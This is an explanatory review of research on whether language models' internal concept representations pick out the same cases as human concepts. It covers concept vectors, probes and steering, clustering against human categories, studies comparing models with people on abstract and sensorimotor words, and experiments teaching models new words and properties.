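# How language models' concept representations generalise from words to cases, and how to test for mismatches

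## What is a concept representation, and what would count as a mismatch?

A language model is a program that learns from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. To be useful for sorting, judging or acting on situations, it has to apply concepts such as curiosity or deception to new ones. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity, called concept representations, that seem to stand for such concepts. A representation may or may not pick out the situations that its concept covers.

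Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, give an example. Some children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours working out its faded entries. Most readers would call the children curious, although the word "curiosity" never appears. (The example illustrates an experiment on whether representations learned from abstract descriptions of a value respond to stories about it.)

### Labels, definitions, cases and extensions

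The word "curiosity" is a label. A definition gives the label's meaning, and Zhang and colleagues use "a strong desire to know or learn something". The diary story describes a case, a particular situation that falls under the concept. The concept's extension is the full set of cases, including those nobody has written down yet.

Labels and cases often appear without each other. The diary story describes a case of curiosity without using the word, while a news item about NASA's Mars rover Curiosity uses the word but may not mention a curious person.

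According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people sort things using prototypes (sets of properties that members typically have), remembered examples and rough theories of what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, as well as the definitions that psychologists first supposed they used. People do count a penguin as a bird, but they sort untypical members like this more slowly and less accurately. The encyclopedia also distinguishes two senses of "picking out", since what a concept refers to can differ from what a thinker sorts under it. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles still has a belief about arthritis, though a mistaken one.

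*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalises the comparison. Let $X$ be the set of texts relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$, where 1 means that a text is valid under that interpretation and 0 means that it is not. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. For texts that describe possible cases, the extension corresponds to the texts where $f^*(x)=1$, and a model with interpretation $f$ is wrong wherever $f(x) \neq f^*(x)$.

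This notation assumes that every text has one right answer. That works well enough for haiku but less well for curiosity, because people disagree about borderline cases. Experimenters also need a source for $f^*$. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write and score the texts from which they learned their representations. With this kind of design, some of the apparent agreement with the concept may be agreement with another language model.

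### From text to a concept vector

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The splits don't always follow grammar. Ruyant mentions in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". The model then looks up each token's vector, which is a list of numbers, in a table. At this point "bat" has the same vector in a sentence about caves as in one about cricket. This vector resembles a static word embedding, a fixed vector that an older kind of program learns for each word from the words that occur near it.

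The vectors then pass through a series of layers. The largest version of GPT-3 has about a hundred layers, and each vector holds over ten thousand numbers. In every layer, the vectors of different tokens influence one another, so the numbers for "bat" come to depend on the rest of the sentence. The numbers that a layer computes for each token are called activations. Because activations depend on context, they could in principle reflect curiosity in a story that never uses the word.

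The simplest way to look for a concept in activations is to take a difference in means. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and controlling concepts in models, define it as follows. Collect the activations $H^+$ at one layer from texts that express the concept, and the activations $H^-$ from texts that do not. Average each set and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

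The result $w$ is a concept vector, a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for the concept. A new token's score is the dot product $h \cdot w$, found by multiplying its activations $h$ by $w$ number by number and adding up the products. Wu and colleagues give a whole text the score of its highest-scoring token, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who use probes, average over all tokens. With the maximum, a single loaded word can decide the score of a long passage.

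The method needs few texts. *Retrieval is Enough* builds each vector from 25 minimal-pair sentences, which are matched to differ in little besides the concept. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) uses 48 examples of the concept and 64 shared negatives, and computes a vector at every layer.

A linear probe has much the same form, but training finds its weights. In Wu and colleagues' version, training adjusts $w$ until the dot product, converted to a probability, separates the positive tokens from the negative ones as well as it can. Other probes predict a graded score. A successful probe shows that one can read the property from the activations, but not that the model's later layers use it.

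Steering tests whether the model uses a concept vector $w$. The experimenter adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model runs and looks for a change in the output. This replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model starts to favour the curious option in a story, the direction has a causal effect on its choices. According to *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a useful direction should both detect a concept and induce it.

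Researchers often report detection performance as an AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The figure depends heavily on which negatives the experimenter chose. Wu and colleagues include hard negatives in their test, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense, but they build their vectors from ordinary negatives shared across concepts.

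### Three places where a mismatch can arise

A mismatch is a systematic difference between the cases a representation picks out and the cases the concept covers. It can arise at three points, each requiring a different test.

A model's stated definition of a concept may not match its judgements about cases. For example, a model might correctly explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, then accept a poem with eight syllables in the middle line. Anyone who can question the model can test for this kind of mismatch, but the test only measures behaviour and doesn't show what went wrong inside the model.

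A mismatch can also occur **between an internal direction and the cases**, where the model's answers may be fine but the concept vector follows something else. As an invented example, suppose activations had only two numbers, the first rising with curiosity and the second with talk of attics, diaries and secrets. (Real activations have thousands of numbers, without such labels.) If the positive texts average (3, 4) and the negative texts average (1, 1), subtracting the second average from the first gives $w = (2, 3)$. A dull inventory of an attic, with activations (1, 5), then scores 2 + 15 = 17, while a plain account of a chemist who stays up all night over a puzzling measurement, with activations (3, 1), scores 6 + 3 = 9.

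The ranking is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct, because the two sets of texts differed in vocabulary as well as in curiosity and the subtraction kept both differences. Adding negative examples about attics in which nobody is curious would help, but adding more texts of the same kind would not.

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, suggests that if models have internal states with content, that content need not match human concepts, because training may reward tracking features of the world that people don't single out. A concept vector may therefore work poorly either because the model divides up situations differently from people or because the vector missed activity that represents the concept well.

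A mismatch can arise between what a model represents and what it acts on. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may recognise instances of a concept and still fail to use the concept to guide its actions. For example, a model could clearly represent curiosity internally while reading about the diary, without this affecting what it advises the children to do next.

Results on AxBench give some reason to treat detection and control separately. Wu and colleagues tested Gemma-2, a family of open Google models, at 2 and 9 billion parameters. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but for steering, prompting (asking for the concept in words) beat every other method. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports a method that did relatively better at steering than at detection, based on 500 concepts in the 2-billion-parameter model. This method,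 a shift adapter, is a trained modification of the model. It scored 0.867 for steering on a scale from 0 to 2, fairly close to the 0.914 of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Used as a detector, the same adapter reached an AUROC of only 0.571, against 0.686 for LoRA.

These experiments test tools that researchers built, so they do not establish how an unaltered model uses its own representations. They do make it unsafe to assume that a tool that detects a concept well will also work well for changing the model's behaviour.

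### Why the pattern matters

A count of a detector's errors can hide which cases it misses, and this matters when the mix of cases changes. For example, two detectors for curiosity might each miss 10 cases in a set of 90 typical and 10 unusual ones. The first misses ten at random, and the second misses all ten unusual ones. In a new collection where half the cases are unusual, the first would still miss about 10 in 100, while the second would miss 50.

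Averaging many scores reduces scattered errors but not systematic ones. The practical worry is clearest with a concept like deception. A detector that responded to the vocabulary of lying, but not to carefully chosen true statements that mislead, would miss the deceptions that people have most trouble spotting themselves.

A good question can expose errors that follow a pattern. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs to see only one or two. The argument goes that short exams work on people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable, so examiners know where to look. If a model misunderstands a concept in a way that no student would, an exam written for students may never test for that misunderstanding. A test for mismatches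 therefore has to include cases chosen to reveal a suspected pattern, and a larger sample of ordinary cases is a poor substitute.

### Descriptions of cases, and whether the words refer

All of this evidence is limited because a text-only model receives only descriptions, and whoever wrote them has already partly classified the behaviour. A reader learns from the word "deciphering" that the children were trying to find something out, whereas a silent film of the same afternoon might only show children bent over an old book. A representation that responds to the diary story is therefore responding to curiosity as a writer has described it. This does not show that the same representation would respond to curiosity in a video or through a robot's camera.

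Philosophers disagree about whether a text-only model's words refer to anything in the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that they may, since reference is easier to achieve than it looks. They imagine Luke, who has heard only one thing about the mathematician Peano, the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete (Gödel did). When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would have said nothing. On this view, Luke's word refers because he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano, and a model's training text has the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim a decisive proof. They leave open whether a model belongs to such a community and whether it can have even a slight, implicit intention to use words as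 others do. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history alone is not enough to determine reference. Whatever history connects "water" with H<sub>2</sub>O also connects it with oxygen, so something else must explain why the word refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and not to oxygen. He adds that the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work the argument draws on, required each speaker to intend to use a name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models have the intentions that meaning requires. Part of their case is that a model encodes "bat" in one vector whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat, which is true of the initial embedding table but not of the activations in later layers.

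Researchers can run these experiments without settling whether a model's representations refer to things in the world. On either view, they can measure whether a direction gives higher scores to descriptions that people label as curiosity. The dispute affects how to word the finding. Someone who accepts reference can say that the model represents curiosity, while a sceptic will say that its activations sort English descriptions in roughly the way that readers do.

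## What is lost when many cases are compressed into one representation?

A difference in means reduces dozens of texts to one list of numbers. Averaging keeps what the cases share and drops most of what sets them apart, so an unusual case can be far from the representation of its own concept.

Suppose a system records only how well animals fly, on a scale from 0 to 1. A robin scores 0.9, a sparrow 0.9, a gull 0.8 and a penguin 0.0, and the system represents "bird" by their mean, 0.65. A bat scores 0.8, so it is 0.15 from the mean, while the penguin is 0.65 from it. Sorting animals by closeness to the mean would therefore include the bat as a bird before the penguin.

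Averaging is only part of the problem, because flying ability was also a poor choice of feature. If each animal gets a second number, 1 for feathers and 0 for none, the bird average becomes (0.65, 1). The penguin, at (0, 1), is still 0.65 away from the average, but the bat, at (0.8, 0), is now about 1.01 away. Any cutoff between those two distances classifies all five animals correctly. A single average can work well if it includes the features that decide membership and gives them enough weight.

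### The cost of a finer summary

Another remedy is to keep two summaries, one for the flying birds and one for the penguin. Two summaries are more accurate than one but take more information to specify, and information theory offers a way to weigh this tradeoff.

Complexity is the mutual information between items and clusters, here the number of bits that an animal's cluster reveals about which animal it is. Picking out one of four equally likely animals takes 2 bits. If all four share a cluster, the cluster reveals nothing and complexity is 0. If the penguin has its own cluster and the other three share one, the cluster identifies the animal one time in four. Three times in four it leaves three candidates, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty. Complexity is then $2 - 0.75 \times 1.58 \approx 0.81$ bits.

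Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the mean of its cluster. If all four birds are in one cluster, it is $(0.25^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.65^2)/4 = 0.1425$. Giving the penguin its own cluster reduces the distortion to about 0.002, because the penguin is then at its cluster's mean and the other three birds are close together.

The total cost of a clustering $C$ of items $X$ adds the two:

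$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

Here $I(X;C)$ is complexity, $D$ is distortion and $\beta$ is the weight given to distortion relative to bits. The split reduces distortion by 0.141 but adds 0.81 bits of complexity, so it is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is above about 5.8. At $\beta = 1$, it is better to leave the penguin with the others. The threshold also depends on the units. If the flying scores ran from 0 to 10, every variance would be a hundred times larger, and the threshold would be about 0.058.

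### Model clusters and human categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used this trade-off to compare language models with people. Their human data come from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. Participants judged how well items fit a category. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash. The combined set has 1,049 items in 34 categories.

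The team tested more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. Most are decoders, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which read text from left to right and predict what comes next. A few are encoders, such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a position. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of static word embeddings, serve as baselines. For each item, the team took the vector from the model's input table, before context has any effect, and the activations from every layer when the item appeared in a sentence of the form "This is a robin."

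To test whether the vectors fall into human categories, they ran k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each vector to the nearest cluster mean and recomputing the means. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. All the models beat chance, with an average AMI of about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating decoders a hundred times its size. Model size made no systematic difference in English, but it did when they machine-translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. They attribute this to smaller models having seen too little text in those languages.

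These figures are favourable because the team picked each model's layer by how well it matched the human categories. The results for the input vectors are harder to judge. The article gives their average AMI as about 0.45, but a table in its appendix has no value above 0.29, and most are below 0.1. The same table lists negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so at least one column is probably mislabelled. The claim that contextual layers recover broad human categories is better supported than the claim that the input vectors already do.

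The results for typicality were much worse. The team measured the similarity between each item's vector and its category's, and checked whether items that people find typical scored higher. The article's text compares "robin" with the category name "bird", but its table captions mention the centre of the cluster, which is an average of cases rather than a label. With the input vectors, rank correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT and from 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec, but most decoders stayed below 0.15 or so. The correlation for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was about 0.15.

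The encoders' advantage here depends heavily on which vectors one uses. At the layer where BERT best recovers the categories, its three typicality correlations fall from 0.38, 0.28 and 0.25 to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. The text encoders of CLIP, a model trained to match captions with images, also lose most of their lead. Among the models with an encoder, only T5 keeps correlations above 0.2 on all three datasets. So a layer can separate birds from furniture quite well but, at least by this measure, contain almost no information about robins being more typical birds than penguins.

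Shani and colleagues suggest that understanding and generating language may call for different architectures. They checked whether training data could explain the difference by comparing model families trained on similar text, and the encoders still did better. A more modest explanation is that the decoder may hold the same knowledge about robins, but not in its activation at the word "robin". That activation has to help predict what comes next, here probably a full stop. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so its activation at a position is more likely to stay close to the word that belongs there.

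### Does tighter compression mean less understanding?

With $\beta = 1$, every model's clusters scored as more efficient than the human categories, at every number of clusters Shani and colleagues tried. They infer, in the article's boldest claim, that language models compress aggressively and lose meaning, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that support flexible reasoning.

The measurement doesn't support this inference. Suppose the invented animals include the bat, and flying ability is the only feature. People would group the four birds together and leave the bat apart. K-means with two clusters puts the bat with the three flying birds and leaves out the penguin. Both groupings have one cluster of four and one cluster of one, so both use 0.72 bits. But distortion is 0.114 for the human grouping and only 0.002 for the k-means grouping. The k-means grouping therefore scores better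 on the objective, although it captures the concept of a bird less well at exactly the same level of compression.

Even on random vectors, k-means would normally beat the human categories on distortion. For a given number of clusters, it looks for the grouping with the least distortion, and the objective then scores that grouping by its distortion in the same vectors, which the people in Rosch's experiments never saw.

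The complexity term also has a problem, because it depends only on the sizes of the clusters. Ten equal clusters have a complexity of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. If a hundred items are split into one cluster of 82 and nine clusters of two, the complexity is only about 1.25 bits, even if the items in the big cluster have little in common. Psychologists chose how many items to put in each human category, whereas k-means can produce clusters of very unequal size, which lowers its complexity.

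The article's results don't fit a simple trade-off between efficient compression and human-like concepts, in which more efficient models would resemble people less. Encoders are more efficient than decoders and match human categories better. During the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 57 saved checkpoints, the match to human categories rose while the model's representations became more efficient by several measures. Static vectors, however, are more efficient than contextual ones but generally match human categories less well.

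Test scores don't support the inference either. Among 13 instruction-tuned models, the correlation between cost and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was −0.20 and not significant. Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that human inefficiency serves flexibility, but the comparison included no people. With only 13 models, a correlation must also exceed about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the usual threshold, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate one.

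Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about efficiency in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*. They argue that language models can develop human-aligned categories through the same principle of efficient compression that shapes human ones. They also found that some state-of-the-art models settle on low-complexity solutions, which make fewer distinctions.

The two views can be reconciled because the compressions they describe are meant to preserve different things. The usual method, the information bottleneck, compresses items while keeping information about something outside the clustering, such as which colour a speaker has in mind. Shani and colleagues had no such outside variable and used closeness in embedding space instead. Human categories may be efficient for talking about the world but summarise a particular model's vectors poorly.

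### Abstract words and bodily experience

Most of Rosch's items are concrete things, such as chairs and fruit. The differences look larger for abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) ran two psychology experiments on 21 language models. In the original experiments, people list whatever properties come to mind for a word. For "art", someone might list a painting, a feeling of awe and a favourite concert.

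The first experiment asked each model for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns, in ten separate runs. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the answers into four kinds: sensorimotor experience, inner states and emotion, social content, and verbal association. Each word's profile was the share of its answers in each kind. For each kind, the team correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words, then averaged the four correlations.

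Llama 3.1 70B came closest to people, with a correlation of 0.375, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.97, the correlation between two panels of people. Bigger or newer models did no better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26, while the small Qwen3 8B reached 0.37. They named more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people.

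The second experiment used 357 words, both abstract and concrete, and covered five properties. On the 236 abstract words, the best model scored 0.36 in the full results (0.33 in the main text), against a ceiling of 0.91. On the concrete words, the models scored between 0.29 and 0.53, against a ceiling of 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues call the gap specific to abstract concepts, but their results suggest only that it is wider for abstract words, since even the best score on concrete words is far below the ceiling.

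Some of the models' distance from the ceiling may come from the design. In the first experiment, people responded to German words, while the models saw English translations. Translation can't be the main cause, because the second experiment avoids it and still finds a large gap. The ceiling is also demanding because it compares whole panels, with a median of about 30 people per word in the second experiment, whereas ten runs of one model may be more like asking one person ten times. Nobody has measured how well a single person questioned that way would match a panel. More runs wouldn't close the gap, since 100 runs of Gemma 3 4B raised its score only from 0.309 to 0.322.

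Using a model to sort the answers had little effect on the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agreed with human labels on 67% of the answers in the first experiment, below the 77% agreement between two human coders. But when the team labelled three leading models' answers by hand instead, the average correlation changed by only about 0.014.

The models did far better when the question named the kind of experience. In a third experiment, they rated how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings. The article puts the human ceiling at 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so it is unclear whether the model falls noticeably short of it. A model can evidently leave the emotional side of "justice" out of a free list and still rate it when asked about it.

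Chlapanis and colleagues also examined two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features of which only a few are active at a time, and searched for features that followed the human ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8. These values are somewhat inflated because the team selected each feature from many candidates using the same ratings. Steering gave further support. When the team fixed the best social feature of the 4-billion-parameter model at a high value, social answers rose by 14.7%, though the magnitude feature moved its target by only 1.7%. The features also responded to some words outside their dimension.

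*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses word ratings to show a different weakness, in how well models recover sensory and motor features. It compares ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Seven dimensions covered properties such as pleasantness, arousal and size, six covered how much one experiences a thing through each sense, and five covered actions with parts of the body.

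To allow for disagreement among people, the team tested whether a model resembled individual people less than people resembled one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons for the seven general dimensions, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily action. The word "flower", for example, appears in many sentences that convey that flowers are pleasant, but in few that describe what people do with them by hand.

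A second analysis treated each word's ratings as a vector and compared the distances between words. If people find "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses", a human-like model should produce the same ordering. Both companies' models again matched people less closely on the action ratings than on the general dimensions. On the sensory ratings, the match was clearly weaker for Google's models but only very slightly weaker for OpenAI's.

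Xu and colleagues suspected that training on images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM on dimensions that people associate with vision. How strongly people associate a dimension with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. But the models in each pair differ in many other ways, and the team describes the analysis as a pilot.

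Results from later models weaken the case that good sensory ratings require visual training. In Chlapanis and colleagues' rating experiment, the text model Qwen 3 8B had a sensory correlation of 0.81, while Qwen 3-VL 8B, which also handles images, had 0.30. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, exceeded 0.85. Bodily movement remains harder for models to rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the senses but 0.12 on movement, and larger models were not reliably better at rating movement.

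The two studies also disagree somewhat about abstract words. Xu and colleagues found no overall link between a word's concreteness and how well models matched people, although models did seem to match people better on some sensory ratings when the words were concrete. *The Grounding Gap* found its lowest scores on abstract words, but it found them in free lists. The models' omissions therefore depend on the question as well as on the concept.

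### Different associations can go with the same cases

None of this shows that the models put cases in the wrong category. A person might list "courtroom", "anger" and "fairness" for "justice" while a model lists "law", "equality" and "judge", yet given a hundred descriptions of court rulings, both might mark exactly the same ones as unjust. A second model might give the same list as the person and still call every ruling just if a judge made it.

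A list of associations doesn't show which cases a model would accept as members of a category. Typicality ratings don't show this either, since a model that rated all birds as equally typical would correlate poorly with human ratings but could still classify every case correctly as a bird or not. How a model extends a newly learned fact about birds to penguins (property inheritance) is a separate question from both membership and typicality.

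The differences still suggest where errors might be. A model that rarely connects injustice with emotion could miss an injustice that a story reveals only through the victim's resentment. To find out, someone would have to ask the model to sort such stories from stories of people who resent fair treatment.

### Context moves each concept differently

So far, each word has had one summary per model or per layer. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) question whether a single fixed summary is the right way to describe how a model represents a word. They studied 23 base models (not later trained to follow instructions) with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters.

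Their main measurement is simple. They put a word in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: justice.", and recorded its activations at a given layer. Then they put it in a prompt that directs attention to one aspect, such as the feelings it evokes or a typical situation involving it. The displacement is the difference between the two:

$$\phi(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0)$$

where $r(w,\tau)$ is the representation of word $w$ in context $\tau$ and $\tau_0$ is the neutral prompt. If context did the same thing to every concept, all the displacements would be equal, and one could correct for context by subtracting a constant.

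The displacements of about a thousand words were far from equal. In the four models for which the article reports this measure, the leading direction of variation explained only 7 to 15% of the variance in the displacements. Abstract words tended to deviate more from the average direction than concrete ones, with correlations between concreteness and deviation of −0.21 to −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less than isolated ones. These modest correlations appeared at all three depths that the team examined.

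The low percentage describes only how displacements vary around their average. This kind of analysis subtracts the average first, and the average may itself be large. Hu and colleagues also report the angular spread around the average direction, which corresponds to a typical angle of roughly 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. At 45 degrees, half of a displacement's squared length lies along the shared direction. So each prompt pushes concepts in a broadly common direction, but each concept also moves a good deal in its own way.

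The movements of individual words carry over from one model to another, so they aren't noise. For each of the 20% of words held back, the team predicted how a prompt would move the word in Llama 3.1 8B by averaging Llama's displacements for other words, giving the most weight to those that moved similarly in Qwen2.5-7B. For example, if the prompt moved "justice" in much the same way as "freedom" and "law" in Qwen, those two words would get high weights in the prediction for "justice" in Llama. The predictions were much better than those made with shuffled weights, both for how far words moved and for the direction peculiar to each word.

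The relations among the concepts were also similar across models, and more so with real prompts than with prompts whose words the team had scrambled. On this account, a concept's relations to other concepts are stable, while its own position shifts with every context. A concept vector built from one kind of text represents the concept as it appears in that kind of text.

A fixed direction may still be useful for detecting the concept when context shifts the activations. Take the direction $w = (2, 3)$ from the invented curiosity detector. If a new context shifts the activations by (3, −2), the score changes by $2 \times 3 - 3 \times 2 = 0$, and the same is true of any multiple of that shift. A shift of (0, 1) raises the score by 3, which might push a dull story over the threshold. The effect therefore depends on how far context moves activations along the detector's direction, which Hu and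 colleagues did not measure. They also tracked the concept's own word across prompts, so their evidence concerns the label and not cases where the word is absent, such as a story about children deciphering a diary that never mentions "curiosity".

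## When a model learns a new word or fact, does it apply it to the right cases?

A model's training text already contains a great deal about concepts such as birds and justice, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned them from definitions, from cases or from the words that tend to appear nearby. Experimenters can avoid this problem by teaching the model a new word or fact. They then know exactly what the lesson contained and can check which cases the model applies it to.

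### A new fact about a familiar category

In property inheritance, someone who learns that birds have a certain hormone assumes that robins have it too. In 1998 Steven Sloman showed that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that penguins are birds. He concluded that people might be judging similarity rather than consulting a stored hierarchy of categories.

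Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, ran a related test on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their prompts asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because "daxable" is a made-up word, a model can't answer from what it already knows about robins. Its score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two possible answers:

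$$P_{rel}(\text{Yes}) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

The test used 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, such as toy and doll, and 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. Half the non-members were the things most similar to the category, and half were the least similar. One of the two similarity measures was based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. This measure represents "bird" as the average of its members, and it places a bee (0.92) closer to "bird" than a penguin (0.82). A model that relied only on this kind of similarity would accept that bees are daxable before accepting that penguins are.

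The models mostly didn't do that. On these pairs they gave the right answer 79 to 85% of the time. Their average score was generally above 0.5 for members, even dissimilar ones, and below 0.5 for non-members, although Llama 3 8B tended to accept the similar non-members. Similarity still made a difference within each group, since the models were readier to say yes to the more similar members and to the more similar non-members. (The overall correlation between similarity and score, 0.59 to 0.68, is harder to interpret. It pools members with non-members, so it partly reflects membership.)

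These results predict a weaker yes for an atypical member such as the penguin than for a robin, and a higher risk of a wrong no. The weaker yes isn't necessarily a mistake. "Birds fly" is acceptable English even though penguins don't fly, so a person who hears that birds are daxable also has some reason to be less sure about penguins. Accepting that bees are daxable too would be a clearer error, but Sloman's experiments didn't include questions about non-members, so there is no human figure to compare with.

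Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations that carries the information "B is a kind of A". They used distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions at one layer and one token. Suppose one prompt asks about birds and robins and another about birds and orchids. The method replaces the orchid prompt's values along those directions with the robin prompt's and leaves everything else unchanged. If the directions carry category membership, the answer should change from no to yes.

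At the best locations, this swap gave the expected answer for 80–85% of new pairs. On a harder set of only dissimilar members and similar non-members, the success rate fell to 63–67%. With the other similarity measure, derived from how words occur in text, the rate fell much less, from 86–90% to 81–85%. The team concludes that the models' representations entangle category membership with similarity.

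Some of the drop may arise simply because the method scores each swap against the correct answer, and the models probably get more of the hard pairs wrong to begin with. If a model already answers no when asked whether penguins are daxable, copying its activations from that prompt is unlikely to produce a yes in another prompt. Even so, the directions are not a clean marker of membership, since a clean marker would work equally well for robins and penguins.

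### A word learned from definitions

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, taught Llama 3.1 8B a new word using only definitions. They replaced a concept's name with a new token in a set of definitions, then adjusted only that token's vector until the model predicted the text as well as possible.

One of their concepts was recasting, a technique for teaching languages. If a pupil writes "she like reading", the teacher replies "She likes reading" and carries on with the conversation, without pointing out the mistake. GPT-5 wrote eight definitions. The model then replied, as the teacher, to 306 answers based on Uruguayan schoolchildren's writing, 215 of which contained errors. The table shows the percentage of replies that recast the answer, and the percentage that corrected it either by recasting or explicitly.

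| Instruction in the prompt | Recast, answer has errors | Recast, no errors | Any correction, answer has errors | Any correction, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about correcting | 23.3 | 7.7 | 47.0 | 7.7 |
| Use the new token's technique | 62.3 | 40.7 | 88.4 | 53.8 |
| Use "recasting" | 16.7 | 41.8 | 94.9 | 70.3 |
| Use "recasting", with all the definitions | 94.0 | 82.4 | 99.5 | 90.1 |

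The model learned how to recast better than it learned when to recast. With the ordinary word "recasting", it usually corrected errors explicitly, whereas with the new token it usually recast them. But with the token it also corrected more than half of the faultless answers, even though a recast only makes sense when there is something to correct. Counting corrections of any kind, it corrected faulty answers more often than faultless ones by 35 percentage points with the token, slightly less than the 39 points with no instruction. For recasts alone, this gap grew from 16 points with no instruction to 22 with the token.

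Putting the full definitions in the prompt produced the most recasting and the least discrimination. It also made the model less likely to follow another instruction, to end with a follow-up question. The model asked one in 63% of its replies, compared with 98% when it had the token.

Similarly, defining "hallucinations", the field's term for a model's plausible but false answers, doesn't enable a model to identify which of its own answers are false. On 1,000 factual questions, telling the model not to generate the new token's concept reduced false answers from 28.7% to 21.9%. Correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. Using the word "hallucinations" instead of the new token had much the same effect.

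Both concepts had almost certainly appeared in Llama's training data, so the new tokens may only have pointed to representations it already had. Sastre and Rosá therefore also trained a token on an invented 35-page article about a fictional landmark, the "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. The model treated the token as a culturally important tower in Montevideo and could use it in analogies, but it often made up the tower's names, dates and height. With a token trained on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower, the model gave accurate facts, which were already in its weights.

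The vector's limited capacity can't fully explain this, because earlier work showed that a single vector trained on only one long passage can make a model reproduce it word for word. Training a vector on many passages at once seems to preserve their common theme but lose details.

### A word learned from cases, and the "lack" answer

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, worked in the other direction, from cases to a word. They added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and, as with Concept Tokens, trained only that word's vector. Each training example paired a question ending in a request such as "Give me a ~concept answer" (the tilde marks the new word) with a response that showed the intended quality, such as flattery or brevity.

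The team then asked the model what the word meant. To test its description, they put the description into the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the behaviour returned. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between normal behaviour and the training examples that the description closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{x - x_{\text{normal}}}{x_{\text{training}} - x_{\text{normal}}}$$

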